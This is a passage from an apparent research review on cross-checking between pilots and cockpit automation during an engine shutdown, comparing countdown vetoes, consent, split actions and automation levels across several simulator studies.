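The pilots had supplied the estimates behind the timer, but they found it too fast once they were flying. One wanted to monitor what was happening, "but this checklist is moving on regardless". This was probably because the estimates described a checklist shared by two people. A lone pilot has to notice the next item, compare it with the engine instruments and think about the consequences, all between other tasks, so the time needed to perform a step is a poor measure of the time needed to check it.

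The researchers conclude that the pilots wanted significantly longer delays, but one pilot warned that a long countdown draws the eye "to the expense of almost everything else". If both complaints are right, changing the length of the countdown will not solve the problem, because a countdown long enough to allow checking would also keep the pilot watching the clock.

Some pilots suggested a button to start the automation when they were ready. They could then set the thrust, begin the descent and talk to air traffic control before the automation did anything to engine 1. This brings the design closer to consent, where the automation waits for the pilot's approval. Saunders and colleagues think it might also allow shorter delays between steps, since the automation would no longer act before the pilot was ready.

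The researchers suspect that training also influenced the reactions. They write that timed actions are more familiar in military flying, while commercial and private pilots learn to identify a problem before responding. They support this with a count of comments from pilots of each background, but with only four people, the count may mostly reflect how much each person talked.

### Too much voice, or the wrong words

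The voice was there to improve transparency, which is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The pilots wanted different things from it:

- One wanted to hear only important outcomes, such as that the engine had been shut down, after the event.
- Another wanted a running account, available on request, of what the machine was doing, "not what's on ECAM", so as to compare the two.
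- A third wanted speech only for critical matters such as cross-checks or a departure from the flight path, because a voice reading checklist items competes with the radio.
- The fourth found the voice "quite nice" but wanted to be able to silence it.

These preferences affect cross-checking differently. An announcement after the event lets the pilot check only the result. A running account can let the pilot check an action before it happens if it names the next action as well as the current one. Several pilots preferred chimes to speech. A chime attracts attention over a busy radio, but the pilot would still have to look at the display to see which engine the machine is about to shut down.

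Saunders and colleagues report that the pilots preferred tones but that spoken messages gave them better awareness of the automation. They drew both conclusions from interviews and did not test awareness separately, so the trial does not show how much speech is worth the interruption.

Pilots had similar complaints about the display, which was crowded but still didn't show them enough about what the machine was doing. The colours may have added to the confusion, since existing Airbus displays use blue for actions the crew must carry out and white for remarks, while the prototype used white for the machine's current step. One pilot could not tell whether a cue meant that the experiment was running or that the automation was acting. Clewley, Nixon and Rukasha (2022), in *Automation transparency and the design of intelligent aircraft engine interfaces*, had already noted significant uncertainty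 about whether transparency always improves performance.

### Share the checklist, or let the machine finish it?

Not all the pilots concluded that the machine should share more of its steps. One said the trial had left them "between two checklist philosophies", with some items for the pilot to tick off and others for the machine to complete. Since the design had already taken the "fully automated, fully monitored route", this pilot thought it better to keep to it.

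Full automation would remove the half-finished checklist and the ambiguous timer, and the pilot would always know who was supposed to act. But in other comments, trial participants insisted that the pilot confirm before the automation operates a fuel switch, so full automation may suit only the steps that are easy to reverse.

Saunders and colleagues leave open whether designers should fit the automation to present cross-checking practice or write new procedures that give the machine more authority and the pilot a supporting role. They recommend settling that question before testing, and they expect the machine to need more authority when the pilot is out of the cockpit. They also suggest using speech only for important information and combining visual cues with physical ones such as a moving lever.

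They propose that a later design keep the pilot involved by asking for confirmation or by splitting a critical switch movement between machine and pilot. The trial did not test either idea.

### No collaborative version to compare

Every version of the prototype ran the checklist on a timer, so the pilots could compare it with their experience of human crews, but not with a machine that asked for confirmation and waited. Their wish for such a machine is a reason to build one, but it is little evidence of how well the machine would work. It might interrupt the flying just as often, or pilots might start saying "confirm" without looking.

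The researchers also did not count how many mistakes the pilots or the machine made, or how many each caught. There was no wrong engine choice to detect, so the trial could not show whether a watchful pilot would catch one. The pilots met the same failure six or eight times, so by the later runs they knew what was coming. In service, an engine failure in cruise is rare and comes as a surprise.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario was unrealistic. An oil-temperature warning did not justify the automation's pace, and the starting altitude left the pilot no chance to manage the descent before the shutdown began. The scenario may therefore have caused some of the irritation. In an engine fire, the same ten seconds might have seemed reasonable, or even slow.

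Some of the findings hold despite the small sample. If one captain misreads a timer in a quiet simulator, the timer can mislead pilots, even if few others would make the same mistake. The missing thrust setting is a flaw in the sequence regardless of who is flying. The preferences about voice and delay are much less certain, since another four pilots might have preferred something else.

An earlier experiment, reported in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021), did compare an automated checklist with a manual one. Six airline pilots used a reproduction of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, and six others used a version that could move switches itself. Those six pressed a button to start the automation and could stop it at any time. Each of the twelve pilots dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic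 leak.

| Median result | Electrical, manual | Electrical, automated | Hydraulic, manual | Hydraulic, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on checklists | 729 | 501 | 322 | 187 |
| Seconds to choose an airport | 475 | 233 | 329 | 158 |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 150 | 37.5 | 50 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Self-rated awareness (higher is better) | 18.5 | 15 | 21 | 16.5 |

With the automation, the checklists took less time and the pilots chose an airport sooner. Linskens and colleagues treat these four differences as statistically significant, but their figures match a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. On a two-sided test, none of the four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Mental effort and awareness did not differ significantly, but with six pilots in each group, the lower awareness scores could still reflect a real loss of awareness.

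The participants acted as pilot monitoring and had no flying to do, so the experiment does not address the case of the Cranfield pilot who could no longer be pilot flying. They all wanted more feedback about what the automation had done, even though they had started it themselves.

The Delft design also left the hardest part of the engine 1 checklist to the pilot. It automated only steps that the aircraft could sense, and excluded irreversible steps, guarded switches and items marked "Confirm". The pilot therefore handled both the thrust lever and the engine start lever, which cuts off the fuel on a Boeing 737.

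## What research on human–autonomy teams says about mutual checking

The Cranfield prototype could move a thrust lever, but it did not check the pilot's actions. Researchers in human–autonomy teaming treat people and highly automated systems as interdependent members of one team. For more than twenty years, they have been working out what a machine would need so that it and a person could check each other. Much of their advice comes from studies of human crews. When they have tried it with pilots and machines, they have mostly recorded whether the pilots liked the result.

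### Noticing an error and doing something about it

Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, drew five components of teamwork from research on human teams: leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behaviour, adaptability and team orientation (roughly, putting the team's goals before one's own). In mutual performance monitoring, team members keep track of each other's work while doing their own. Backup behaviour is the help that follows, such as pointing out an error, assisting with a task, or taking it over from a colleague who has too much to do.

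A pilot monitors by noticing a colleague's hand on the wrong master switch, and provides backup by saying "that's engine 2." Backup works only if the colleague listens. In simulated emergencies, first officers in weak crews suggested more plans than those in successful crews, apparently because their captains were not leading. Some of these captains ignored or dismissed the suggestions.

*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a review for NASA that recounts those simulations, turns both behaviours into requirements for a cockpit system. To monitor the pilot, the system has to flag an input that conflicts with earlier inputs, the state of the aircraft or the current plan. It then has to suggest a correction, or make one if the matter is critical enough, and explain why. It also has to show its status, current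 activity and goals so that the pilot can monitor it. For backup, the pilot must be able to ask for help and the system must be able to offer it, which requires estimating how busy the pilot is from the phase of flight, the number of tasks waiting, or measurements of the pilot's behaviour and body.

For the engine 1 checklist, monitoring looks easier to build than backup. A program can detect a mismatch if the pilot names engine 2 when the oil-temperature warning is for engine 1. Backup requires judging whether the pilot is too busy to handle the radio as well, which takes more guesswork.

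But checking pilots' actions against a checklist works only if the checklist suits the situation. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The crew answered a stream of alerts for more than 90 minutes, and the ECAM display often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots eventually set the listed actions aside and worked out which systems they still had. A machine that checked them against the checklist alone would have counted that decision as an error. Human crew members can avoid this mistake because they share an understanding of the whole situation, which Mosier and colleagues call a precondition for monitoring.

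Research on crews also suggests how a machine should word an objection. Captains and first officers rated a request for action as more effective when it came with a reason, presumably because the listener could then check the reason. For example, a machine could tell the pilot "Engine 2 oil temperature is normal" instead of just "wrong engine", so that the pilot knows which reading to check.

### What makes a machine a "team player"

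Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability is much the same as transparency. Directability means users can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need to step in. The Cranfield prototype had poor directability because any intervention switched the whole system off.

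In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) start from the usually unspoken agreement that people make when they work together. Partners maintain it by acknowledging messages, reporting back what they took them to mean, and showing that they are getting ready for the next step. A machine that joined in would have to be predictable and directable, make its status and intentions obvious, and read those of its partners. It would also have to negotiate goals, help direct attention to the right thing, and limit the effort needed to coordinate.

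Reporting back the meaning of a message is especially useful in a cross-check. If the pilot calls for the engine 1 master switch and the machine answers only "confirm", the pilot knows that it received something but not which engine it registered. The answer "engine 1 master switch, confirm" identifies the engine, so the pilot can catch a speech-recognition error before anybody cuts the fuel.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put interdependence at the centre of design. In their method, coactive design, engineers ask how each party depends on the other. Engineers had usually asked which tasks to give the machine and how closely a person should control it. Johnson and colleagues also add predictability to the two properties that Christoffersen and Woods wanted, meaning that each party's behaviour has to be regular enough for the other to plan around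 it.

Designers using the method list who can perform each step of a task, who can support it, and what each party needs to see. Mosier and colleagues describe how this changed the design of a disaster-relief robot that had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The robot could grasp and lift the hose, but when it did so alone, neither the robot nor its human partner could check its grip. The designers chose a shared version in which the person could watch the movement, anticipate it and correct it.

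An engine shutdown can have the same weakness if the machine turns the master switch but has no sensor to show whether the fuel valve has closed. Somebody has to verify the result, so the design must give the pilot a fuel-flow reading and the time to look at it.

Supporters of coactive design wanted people and machines to be equally committed to being observable, predictable and directable. But when Mosier and colleagues reviewed the approach, the supporters' publications explained only how to give machines these properties. They did not explain how a machine would observe, predict or direct a person, so they offered little help with designing the machine's check of the pilot.

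Some of the best evidence for observability comes from human pilots who could not see each other. *Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, 2018) describes a NASA experiment in which ten crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When separated, the pilots seemed less sure who had control, whether the other pilot was entering an altitude, and whether an action was complete. In a second experiment, with 18 crews, NASA added shared charts, a video link, and indicators showing who was responsible for what. With the indicators, the crews talked more, shared more information relevant to the decision, and responded to each other more.

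Like the separated crews, a pilot working with software has no hand to watch. The indicators suggest that a display can replace some of the missing information, at least between two people with the same training.

### NASA's agreements about who does what

NASA's researchers based their approach on crew resource management. Battiste and colleagues give it three principles:

- Transparency: the pilot can find out what the machine is doing and why.
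- Two-way communication: the pilot and the machine exchange goals, reasons and levels of confidence in a shared vocabulary.
- Human-directed execution: a person makes the final decision, although that person can delegate tasks to the machine in advance.

The pilot and the automation need to inform each other because each has information the other lacks. Shively and colleagues point out that in a medical diversion, the pilot may know more than the machine about the hospitals near an airport. They also propose a "scratch pad" on which the pilot enters a plan and the machine returns a forecast of the risk, fuel use and arrival time. This would let the machine check the plan before the pilot acts on it. The scratch pad suits a diversion better than an engine fire because the pilot has minutes to spare.

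They propose working agreements that set who does what, much as standard procedures do for two pilots. The airline or manufacturer could write an agreement before the flight, and the crew would activate it when the situation it covers arises. An agreement can include conditions, so the machine might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then have to prompt the pilot to decide whether to continue. It can also set when the machine must alert the pilot, so that it does not propose a new route every time the wind shifts.

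For the engine 1 checklist, a working agreement could state that the machine moves the thrust lever once the pilot has confirmed the lever, and that the pilot turns the master switch once the machine has confirmed the switch. The agreement needs to include the machine's confirmation because under human-directed execution, where the machine only recommends and the pilot always decides, the pilot checks the machine's proposal but nothing checks the pilot's final action.

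### Twelve airline pilots choose where to divert

NASA tried these principles on a program that recommends airports for a diversion. In the teaming version, the user selects a "play", a prepared plan for an event such as a medical emergency. The program then ranks the airports and shows the data behind the ranking, such as distance, weather and medical facilities. The user can move sliders to give one factor more weight and then ask for a new ranking. A checklist shows which steps are assigned to the user and which to the program.

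In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2017) first tested human-autonomy teaming at a ground station. Four dispatchers and two pilots each looked after up to 30 aircraft, once with the teaming features and once without. All six preferred having the features. They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, rating their confidence 7.8 out of 9 on average with the features and 6.3 without. This was one of the few significant differences, but confidence can rise whether or not the choices improve.

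The cockpit test used twelve airline pilots and a Boeing 737 simulator in Iowa. Each pilot flew six scenarios of about 12 to 15 minutes, three with the teaming features on a tablet and three with a plainer version, which recommended airports without giving reasons and left the pilot with paper checklists. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming in Cockpit Applications*, recorded what the pilots did:

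- They took almost exactly as long to resolve the events with either version.
- With the teaming features, they spent about 47 per cent of that time looking at the tablet and 10 per cent on documents. With the plainer version, the figures were 34 and 18 per cent.
- Five of the twelve never moved the sliders, and two more moved them in only one scenario.
- In the most serious events, four pilots accepted the program's first choice with the teaming features and six did so without them. Four and three pilots respectively rejected every recommendation.

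The sliders were supposed to provide two-way communication, but most pilots barely used them. The pilots had little training on the tools, and a pilot dealing with a fire in the wheel well may not want to adjust weightings. The rejections are harder to interpret because they could reflect careful checking or distrust, and nobody can tell the two apart without knowing which recommendations were poor.

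The pilots significantly preferred the teaming version, and *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, 2018) also reports that they generally favoured it. But their ratings of workload, awareness and trust did not differ between the versions. According to the abstract of the paper by Battiste and colleagues, pilots reported less workload, but the results section reports no difference. Pilots may have preferred the teaming version partly because it had an electronic checklist instead of a paper one, which is more a convenience than a form of teamwork.

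### Twenty pilots and a Playbook

The plays in NASA's tool come from Playbook, a way of delegating work to a machine much as a sports team calls a rehearsed move. Researchers have measured its effects mainly with drones. Mosier and colleagues describe a simulation by Fern and Shively (2009) in which operators could send three drones on one play. The operators performed better and had a lower workload with these plays than when they steered by hand or used scripts for one drone at a time.

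Later trials added targets that no play covered, so operators had to take manual control. In one trial, having plays for the rest of the run helped them cope. In a longer one, the first such target disrupted operators with plays more than those with manual tools, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Delegation therefore need not leave people unready to step in, but they may have the most trouble with the first surprise, which matters for events as rare as an engine failure.

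Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) put Playbook into a simulated single-pilot cockpit, where twenty pilots shared a flight with an automated co-pilot. The pilots liked the interface for working with it. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) report in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* that the pilots handed over as many tasks as they could and felt they had become supervisors. They used the interface to follow the automated co-pilot's actions and reasoning. They did not think their workload was much higher than with two pilots, but they still preferred a human colleague.

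All of this is opinion, and it does not show whether the pilots or the machine caught any errors. The role the pilots described also makes checking lopsided, because a supervisor who delegates nearly everything has many of the machine's actions to check and takes few actions that the machine could check.

In a separate experiment, Tokadlı and Dorneich measured the performance of 44 people handling problems on a simulated Mars station with an automated assistant. One version of the assistant reported through a single panel of text and sound. The other also showed its actions graphically throughout the display. Participants resolved problems faster with the single panel when they had little to do, but faster with the graphical version when they were busy, because they could see what the assistant was doing. A lone pilot with a failing engine is busy, so this result favours marking the affected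 lever and engine on the display over adding another line of text.

### The dispute over machines as teammates

Some researchers reject the idea of a machine teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools under human control, because people remain responsible for what a machine does and the word "teammate" blurs this. If a pilot cuts the fuel to the healthy engine after a colleague has said "confirm", both can be asked to explain their mistake. If a machine gave the confirmation, the pilot, the airline or the manufacturer has to answer for it.

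Pritchett made a different objection in 2009, arguing that automation cannot be a team member because it lacks thoughts and feelings comparable to a human's. Mosier and colleagues reply that a machine needs only the knowledge and ability to do what teamwork requires. Shively and colleagues address the worry about responsibility by keeping the pilot in command as the team's leader.

These replies show that designers can borrow from human teamwork without pretending that the machine is a person, but misplaced trust is still a danger. Tokadlı and Dorneich cite studies in which people expected more of a machine that looked and acted more human, and they warn that people trust and use the machine less when it fails to meet those expectations. Yet the pilots in the Playbook study asked for more human-like conversation and appearance. A friendly voice without better checking would only make the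 machine seem more capable, but a designer can safely meet part of the pilots' request by having the machine give reasons and repeat back what it has registered.

Experiments outside aviation also give reason for caution. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

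The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they used old systems. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, the same one-way check that human-directed execution produces. The average is therefore weak evidence about a procedure in which the machine also checks the person's choice.

Newer aviation work has not yet filled that gap. The conference paper *Implementation of Human - AI teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* treats prompt engineering, or instructing an AI model, as a skill pilots should learn. It cites a 2026 result in which this skill improved task success in single-pilot scenarios by 64 per cent, but task success does not show whether the pilot would have noticed a wrong answer. The Cranfield trial, also from 2026, did not test mutual checking either.

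### Requirements for the engine 1 checklist

The dispute over the word "teammate" matters less to a designer than the specific behaviours, most of which translate directly into the engine-shutdown procedure.

| Requirement | In the engine 1 checklist | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show the intended action and the reason for it | Mark the lever and show the oil temperature before anything moves | Separated human crews lost track of each other's actions; busy users on the simulated Mars station worked faster with graphical cues |
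| Repeat back what was understood | "Engine 1 master switch, confirm" | Common among effective human crews |
| Let the pilot redirect a single step | "Not yet" holds the lever and keeps the rest of the checklist running | Complaints from pilots in the Cranfield trial |
| Agree in advance who performs and who verifies each step | Assign both roles for every item | Users liked NASA's shared checklists, which assigned tasks but not checks |
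| Compare the pilot's intended action with the aircraft's state | Flag a call for engine 2 when engine 1 is overheating | A proposal by Mosier and colleagues and by Shively and colleagues |

The NASA and Playbook results don't include how many wrong actions a pilot or a machine caught. Two experiments in the review by Mosier and colleagues come closer to measuring this. In Mercado and colleagues (2016), people using an automated agent to choose the best plan for a group of unmanned vehicles performed better when the agent also showed its reasoning and uncertainty. They took no longer and reported no more workload, although other studies have found that extra explanation takes more time and effort. Choosing the best plan includes recognising when the agent has suggested a worse one, so this is some evidence that transparency helps a person check a machine.

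In the other experiment, Kaber and colleagues (2000) simulated a remotely controlled robot handling nuclear material. More automation improved performance until the automation failed, and then people who had kept an intermediate share of control did best. That supports leaving the pilot with a real part in the shutdown. But both experiments tested how people cope with a machine's errors, and neither included a machine that could stop a person's error, such as choosing the wrong engine.

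## Choosing who acts, who confirms and how long to wait

A pilot can play a real part in an engine shutdown without approving every item on the checklist. Pulling back the wrong thrust lever does less harm than cutting the wrong fuel supply and is easier to correct. The designer therefore has to decide, for each action, who performs it, who confirms it, and how long either party waits for the other. The Cranfield prototype used the same kind of countdown for all its automated steps.

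### Sorting the actions

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how bad an error would be, and how much time there is. A designer could sort a checklist in six steps:

1. Break it into single actions. "Shut down engine 1" includes at least moving the thrust lever to idle, turning off the master switch and checking that the engine has stopped.
2. Work out how the pilot would undo each action and how long that would take.
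3. Describe the worst way to get it wrong, such as moving the other engine's control or moving the right one too early.
4. Estimate how long the action can wait before the delay does harm.
5. Estimate how long a busy pilot needs to check it.
6. Decide what happens if nobody answers.

How easily a pilot can undo an action depends on the control and the phase of flight. In cruise, a pilot who pulls back the wrong thrust lever can push it forward again and lose only a little speed or height. The TransAsia pilot made that mistake shortly after take-off, when the aircraft had very little height to lose. If a pilot turns off the wrong engine's master switch, recovery is slow in any phase, because the engine has to restart before it gives thrust, and it may not restart.

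Step 3 is included because cutting the fuel to an engine that is already failing can seem safer than it is. The designer should rate the severity of an error by what would happen if someone turned the neighbouring switch instead.

The answers suggest a starting point for each action:

| Kind of action | Enough time to check it first? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little harm if wrong | Not needed | The machine acts and reports |
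| Easy to undo, but delay has a cost | Yes | Veto |
| Hard to undo, or dangerous if wrong | Yes | Consent, split action, or the pilot acts and the machine confirms |
| Dangerous to delay | No | The machine acts under conditions agreed beforehand, and the pilot can override it |

Two sensible designers could still put the same lever in different rows. The last row needs particular care, because an action can be dangerous both to delay and to get wrong.

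Airline pilots' preferences mostly fit this sorting. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred that automation act only with their explicit consent, most often because this kept them in control. They were more willing to let it act on its own when time was short, their workload was high, or the task was not critical.

Giving the machine more freedom over non-critical tasks is easy to defend. It is harder to defend giving it more freedom because the pilot is busy, since a busy pilot wants fewer questions but is also less likely to catch a wrong action before a countdown ends.

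### Five ways to share an action

When the machine acts and reports, the pilot checks the result afterwards. This suits an action such as bringing up the fuel page on a display. The machine also has to report when it is close to its limits. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power on one engine in cruise near San Francisco. The autopilot kept the wings level with increasing control force, but the crew could not easily see how much force it was applying. When they disconnected it, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

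With a veto, the machine announces the step and its reason, starts a countdown, and acts at zero unless the pilot stops it. The machine treats silence as permission, whatever the reason for the silence. A usable veto needs a way to hold one item without switching off the rest, which the Cranfield prototype lacked.

Under consent, the machine proposes the step and shows the evidence, and the pilot compares the two and answers. The machine acts only if the pilot agrees, and then reports the result. If the pilot doesn't answer, the control stays where it is. The choice between veto and consent therefore depends on step 6 of the sorting, and on whether an unchecked action or a missing action would do more harm.

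Merlin Labs, an American start-up, is flying a system that waits for the pilot's approval before it acts. In CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026), a reporter rides in a Cessna Caravan whose software listens to a mock air traffic controller and answers by radio. When the test pilot says "Authorize", the aircraft begins turning to its new course. A one-word approval suits a turn because the pilot can reverse it in seconds. Before the automation moves a fuel switch, the pilot's reply should also name the engine.

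Saunders and colleagues suggest splitting the action for critical switches between the two parties, so that neither part has any effect by itself. For example, the pilot could name engine 1, the machine could unlock that engine's master switch, and the pilot could then turn it. If the pilot tried engine 2's switch by mistake, it would not move.

The order of those steps matters. If the machine released a switch first and lit it up, the pilot might turn whichever switch was lit, and both would be relying on the machine's diagnosis. A lock could also jam during a fire, so the pilot needs a guarded way to release it by hand.

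The last arrangement is the Airbus exchange with the machine confirming. The pilot names and touches the control, then moves it once the machine has confirmed it. The designer also has to plan for the machine not responding, because a pilot with a burning engine cannot wait indefinitely for a computer that has stopped working.

### Where they fall on the usual scales

Engineers often describe such arrangements by level of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides, acts, and chooses whether to tell anyone. The levels in between that matter most here are these:

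- Level 4: the computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
- Level 5: the computer carries out the action if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer tells the person in plenty of time to stop the action.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then tells the person what it did.

Pilots and aviation researchers more often use terms from Charles Billings of NASA, whose *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out principles for dividing control between pilots and automation. In management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees. In management by exception, it can start an action itself, and the pilot steps in only to object.

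| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Sheridan and Verplank | Billings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | The machine has already acted | Level 7 | Management by exception, or autonomous operation if the pilot cannot intervene |
| Veto | The machine acts | Level 6 | Management by exception |
| Consent | The machine waits | Level 5 | Management by consent |
| Split action | The action stays unfinished | Between levels 4 and 5 | Closest to management by consent |
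| Pilot acts, machine confirms | The pilot waits, then uses a backup check | Level 1 | Manual control |

As the bottom row shows, both scales rank how much of the deciding and acting the machine does, but don't account separately for checking. A cockpit where the machine confirms every critical switch would count as level 1, and so would one where the machine does nothing. Specifying a level of automation therefore doesn't specify a cross-check.

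### When consent breaks down

Consent protects the aircraft only if the pilot can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, the pilots received clearances (instructions and permissions from air traffic control) and had to decide whether to let the automation carry them out. Every scenario contained a different conflict that should have made them object or intervene.

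Some conflicts came from incompatible goals in the clearance itself, and others from the automation implementing a sound clearance badly. The pilots often missed both kinds, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly with faulty implementation, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

According to Olson, when a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because the new runway may lie in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. The runway changes as the pilot requested, so nothing prompts the pilot to look for the missing limits.

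In the same simulator work, Olson found that loading clearances into the aircraft's systems automatically saved the pilots some typing but left them less aware of their current altitude. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were flying at. When the aircraft then climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed one error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice that the automation was behaving wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience in service to make up for it.

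Consent has also failed in airline service. In September 2017, a fault in an Alaska Airlines aircraft's communications unit stopped a climb instruction from reaching the crew. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* recounts that someone reset the unit before the next flight, and it delivered the old message to the new crew as if it were current. They accepted it and climbed 1,000 feet. The instruction was genuine and looked reasonable, so its age was the only sign that it no longer applied.

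These cases suggest what a request for consent should contain. Before the pilot turns off engine 1, the display should list what else the aircraft will lose, including that engine's electrical generator, because people tend to overlook side effects they did not ask for. It should show both engines' oil temperatures side by side, so the pilot doesn't have to search for them, and how old the readings are. The request should expire if the readings change, because a pilot who says "confirm" forty seconds late may be agreeing to something that is no longer true.

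Olson and Sarter's results show that waiting for the pilot's approval solves only part of the problem, even before pilots start approving out of habit. The results don't support using a countdown to veto instead, because the study did not compare consent with a veto. A pilot who cannot spot a bad proposal when the automation waits for an answer is unlikely to spot it before a timer runs out.

### What Army aviators did when the machine took over

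Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared automation that needs the pilot's consent to take over a task with automation that takes over without it. In a desktop exercise, 24 US Army aviators did four jobs at once: tracking a target with a joystick, putting out warning lights, retuning radios and balancing fuel tanks. A computer model estimated how busy each aviator was. The system could take over a job when the estimate was too high and give one back when it was too low.

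In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the system made the transfer, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. Each aviator tried both kinds with a plain display and with a transparent one, which added a panel showing the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a handoff.

The researchers froze the exercise at intervals and asked questions about it. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

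| What the questions tested | Plain, forced | Plain, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Understanding was clearly better when the aviators controlled the handoff. But part of the gain may just be memory, because one question asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and someone who flipped the switch is more likely to remember it. The aviators also became somewhat worse at noticing the current state, such as which lights were on.

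Voluntary handoffs also changed where the aviators looked. With the transparent display, the share of their looking time that went to the fuel tanks while the system was managing them fell from 33 to 14 per cent. Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy trust. For cross-checking, the result is mixed, because they deliberately built the system to manage the tanks imperfectly, with a target score of 80 per cent, and an aviator who looks away is less likely to catch its errors.

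Their conclusions about transparency are harder to accept. They write that the transparent display raised workload and weakened anticipation, and recommend plain displays as the default. But in their data, average anticipation was much better with the transparent display. The two workload measures that differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights, also favour it after allowing for the reversed scoring. The pilots' ratings of their workload barely changed.

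The plain display scored higher on understanding, but by only 0.03 when handoffs were voluntary. Pilots using it also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks more often, which the researchers count as better awareness. If the published averages are correct, such mixed results are a poor reason to hide a machine's reasoning from a pilot. Also, the extra panel explained the pilot's workload, which differs from explaining why an engine needs to be shut down.

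The experiment modestly supports asking first for the engine 1 checklist. It had no veto condition, so it cannot show whether a chance to object would have worked as well. The aviators also did not have to reject a dangerous proposal, since every handoff involved a routine job they could do themselves.

### When waiting would defeat the purpose

Some fighter aircraft, including the F-16, have automatic ground-collision avoidance. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does not wait for the pilot to confirm, because the pilot may be unconscious from the forces of a hard turn or looking at something else.

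The pilot keeps some control. The system waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. In effect, pilots and their air force have agreed to the action before the flight. Vogl and colleagues, who otherwise favour voluntary handoffs, also accept forced takeovers to avoid a collision or a loss of control. They want the system to justify the takeover clearly and give the pilot a quick way to regain control.

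An engine fire is also urgent, but urgency justifies acting without an answer only if the machine is very likely to be right or its mistakes do little harm. An engine shutdown in cruise seldom meets either condition. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and some height, while a needless shutdown can deprive the aircraft of a healthy engine. The evidence for a fire is often less clear too, as in the Airbus fire where the engine's other indications looked normal.

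### Timing a countdown

A veto is a cross-check only if the pilot can finish checking before the machine acts. Suppose a pilot who is also flying the aircraft needs these times for one item. The figures are illustrative, and a designer would have to measure the real ones in a simulator.

| Part of the check | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the announcement | 3 |
| Reading the proposed action | 2 |
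| Comparing it with both engines' instruments | 5 |
| Finding and pressing the stop button | 2 |
| Total | 12 |

With a 10-second countdown, the machine moves the lever 2 seconds before this pilot could stop it. Even if the designer specified level 6, the system operates at level 7 for this pilot, meaning the machine acts and the pilot finds out afterwards.

The countdown still takes up the pilot's attention. If a check takes 12 seconds and each of eight items has a 10-second countdown, a pilot who watches them all spends 80 seconds without completing a single check. Raising each countdown to 15 seconds leaves a margin of 3 seconds per item and brings the total to 120 seconds. If a radio call might occupy the first 8 seconds, the pilot needs 20 seconds for each item, or 160 in all. The Cranfield pilots' complaints that the timer was too fast and that a long one would monopolise attention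 are therefore compatible.

The countdown has to satisfy two limits:

time for a slow check < countdown < time before delay does harm

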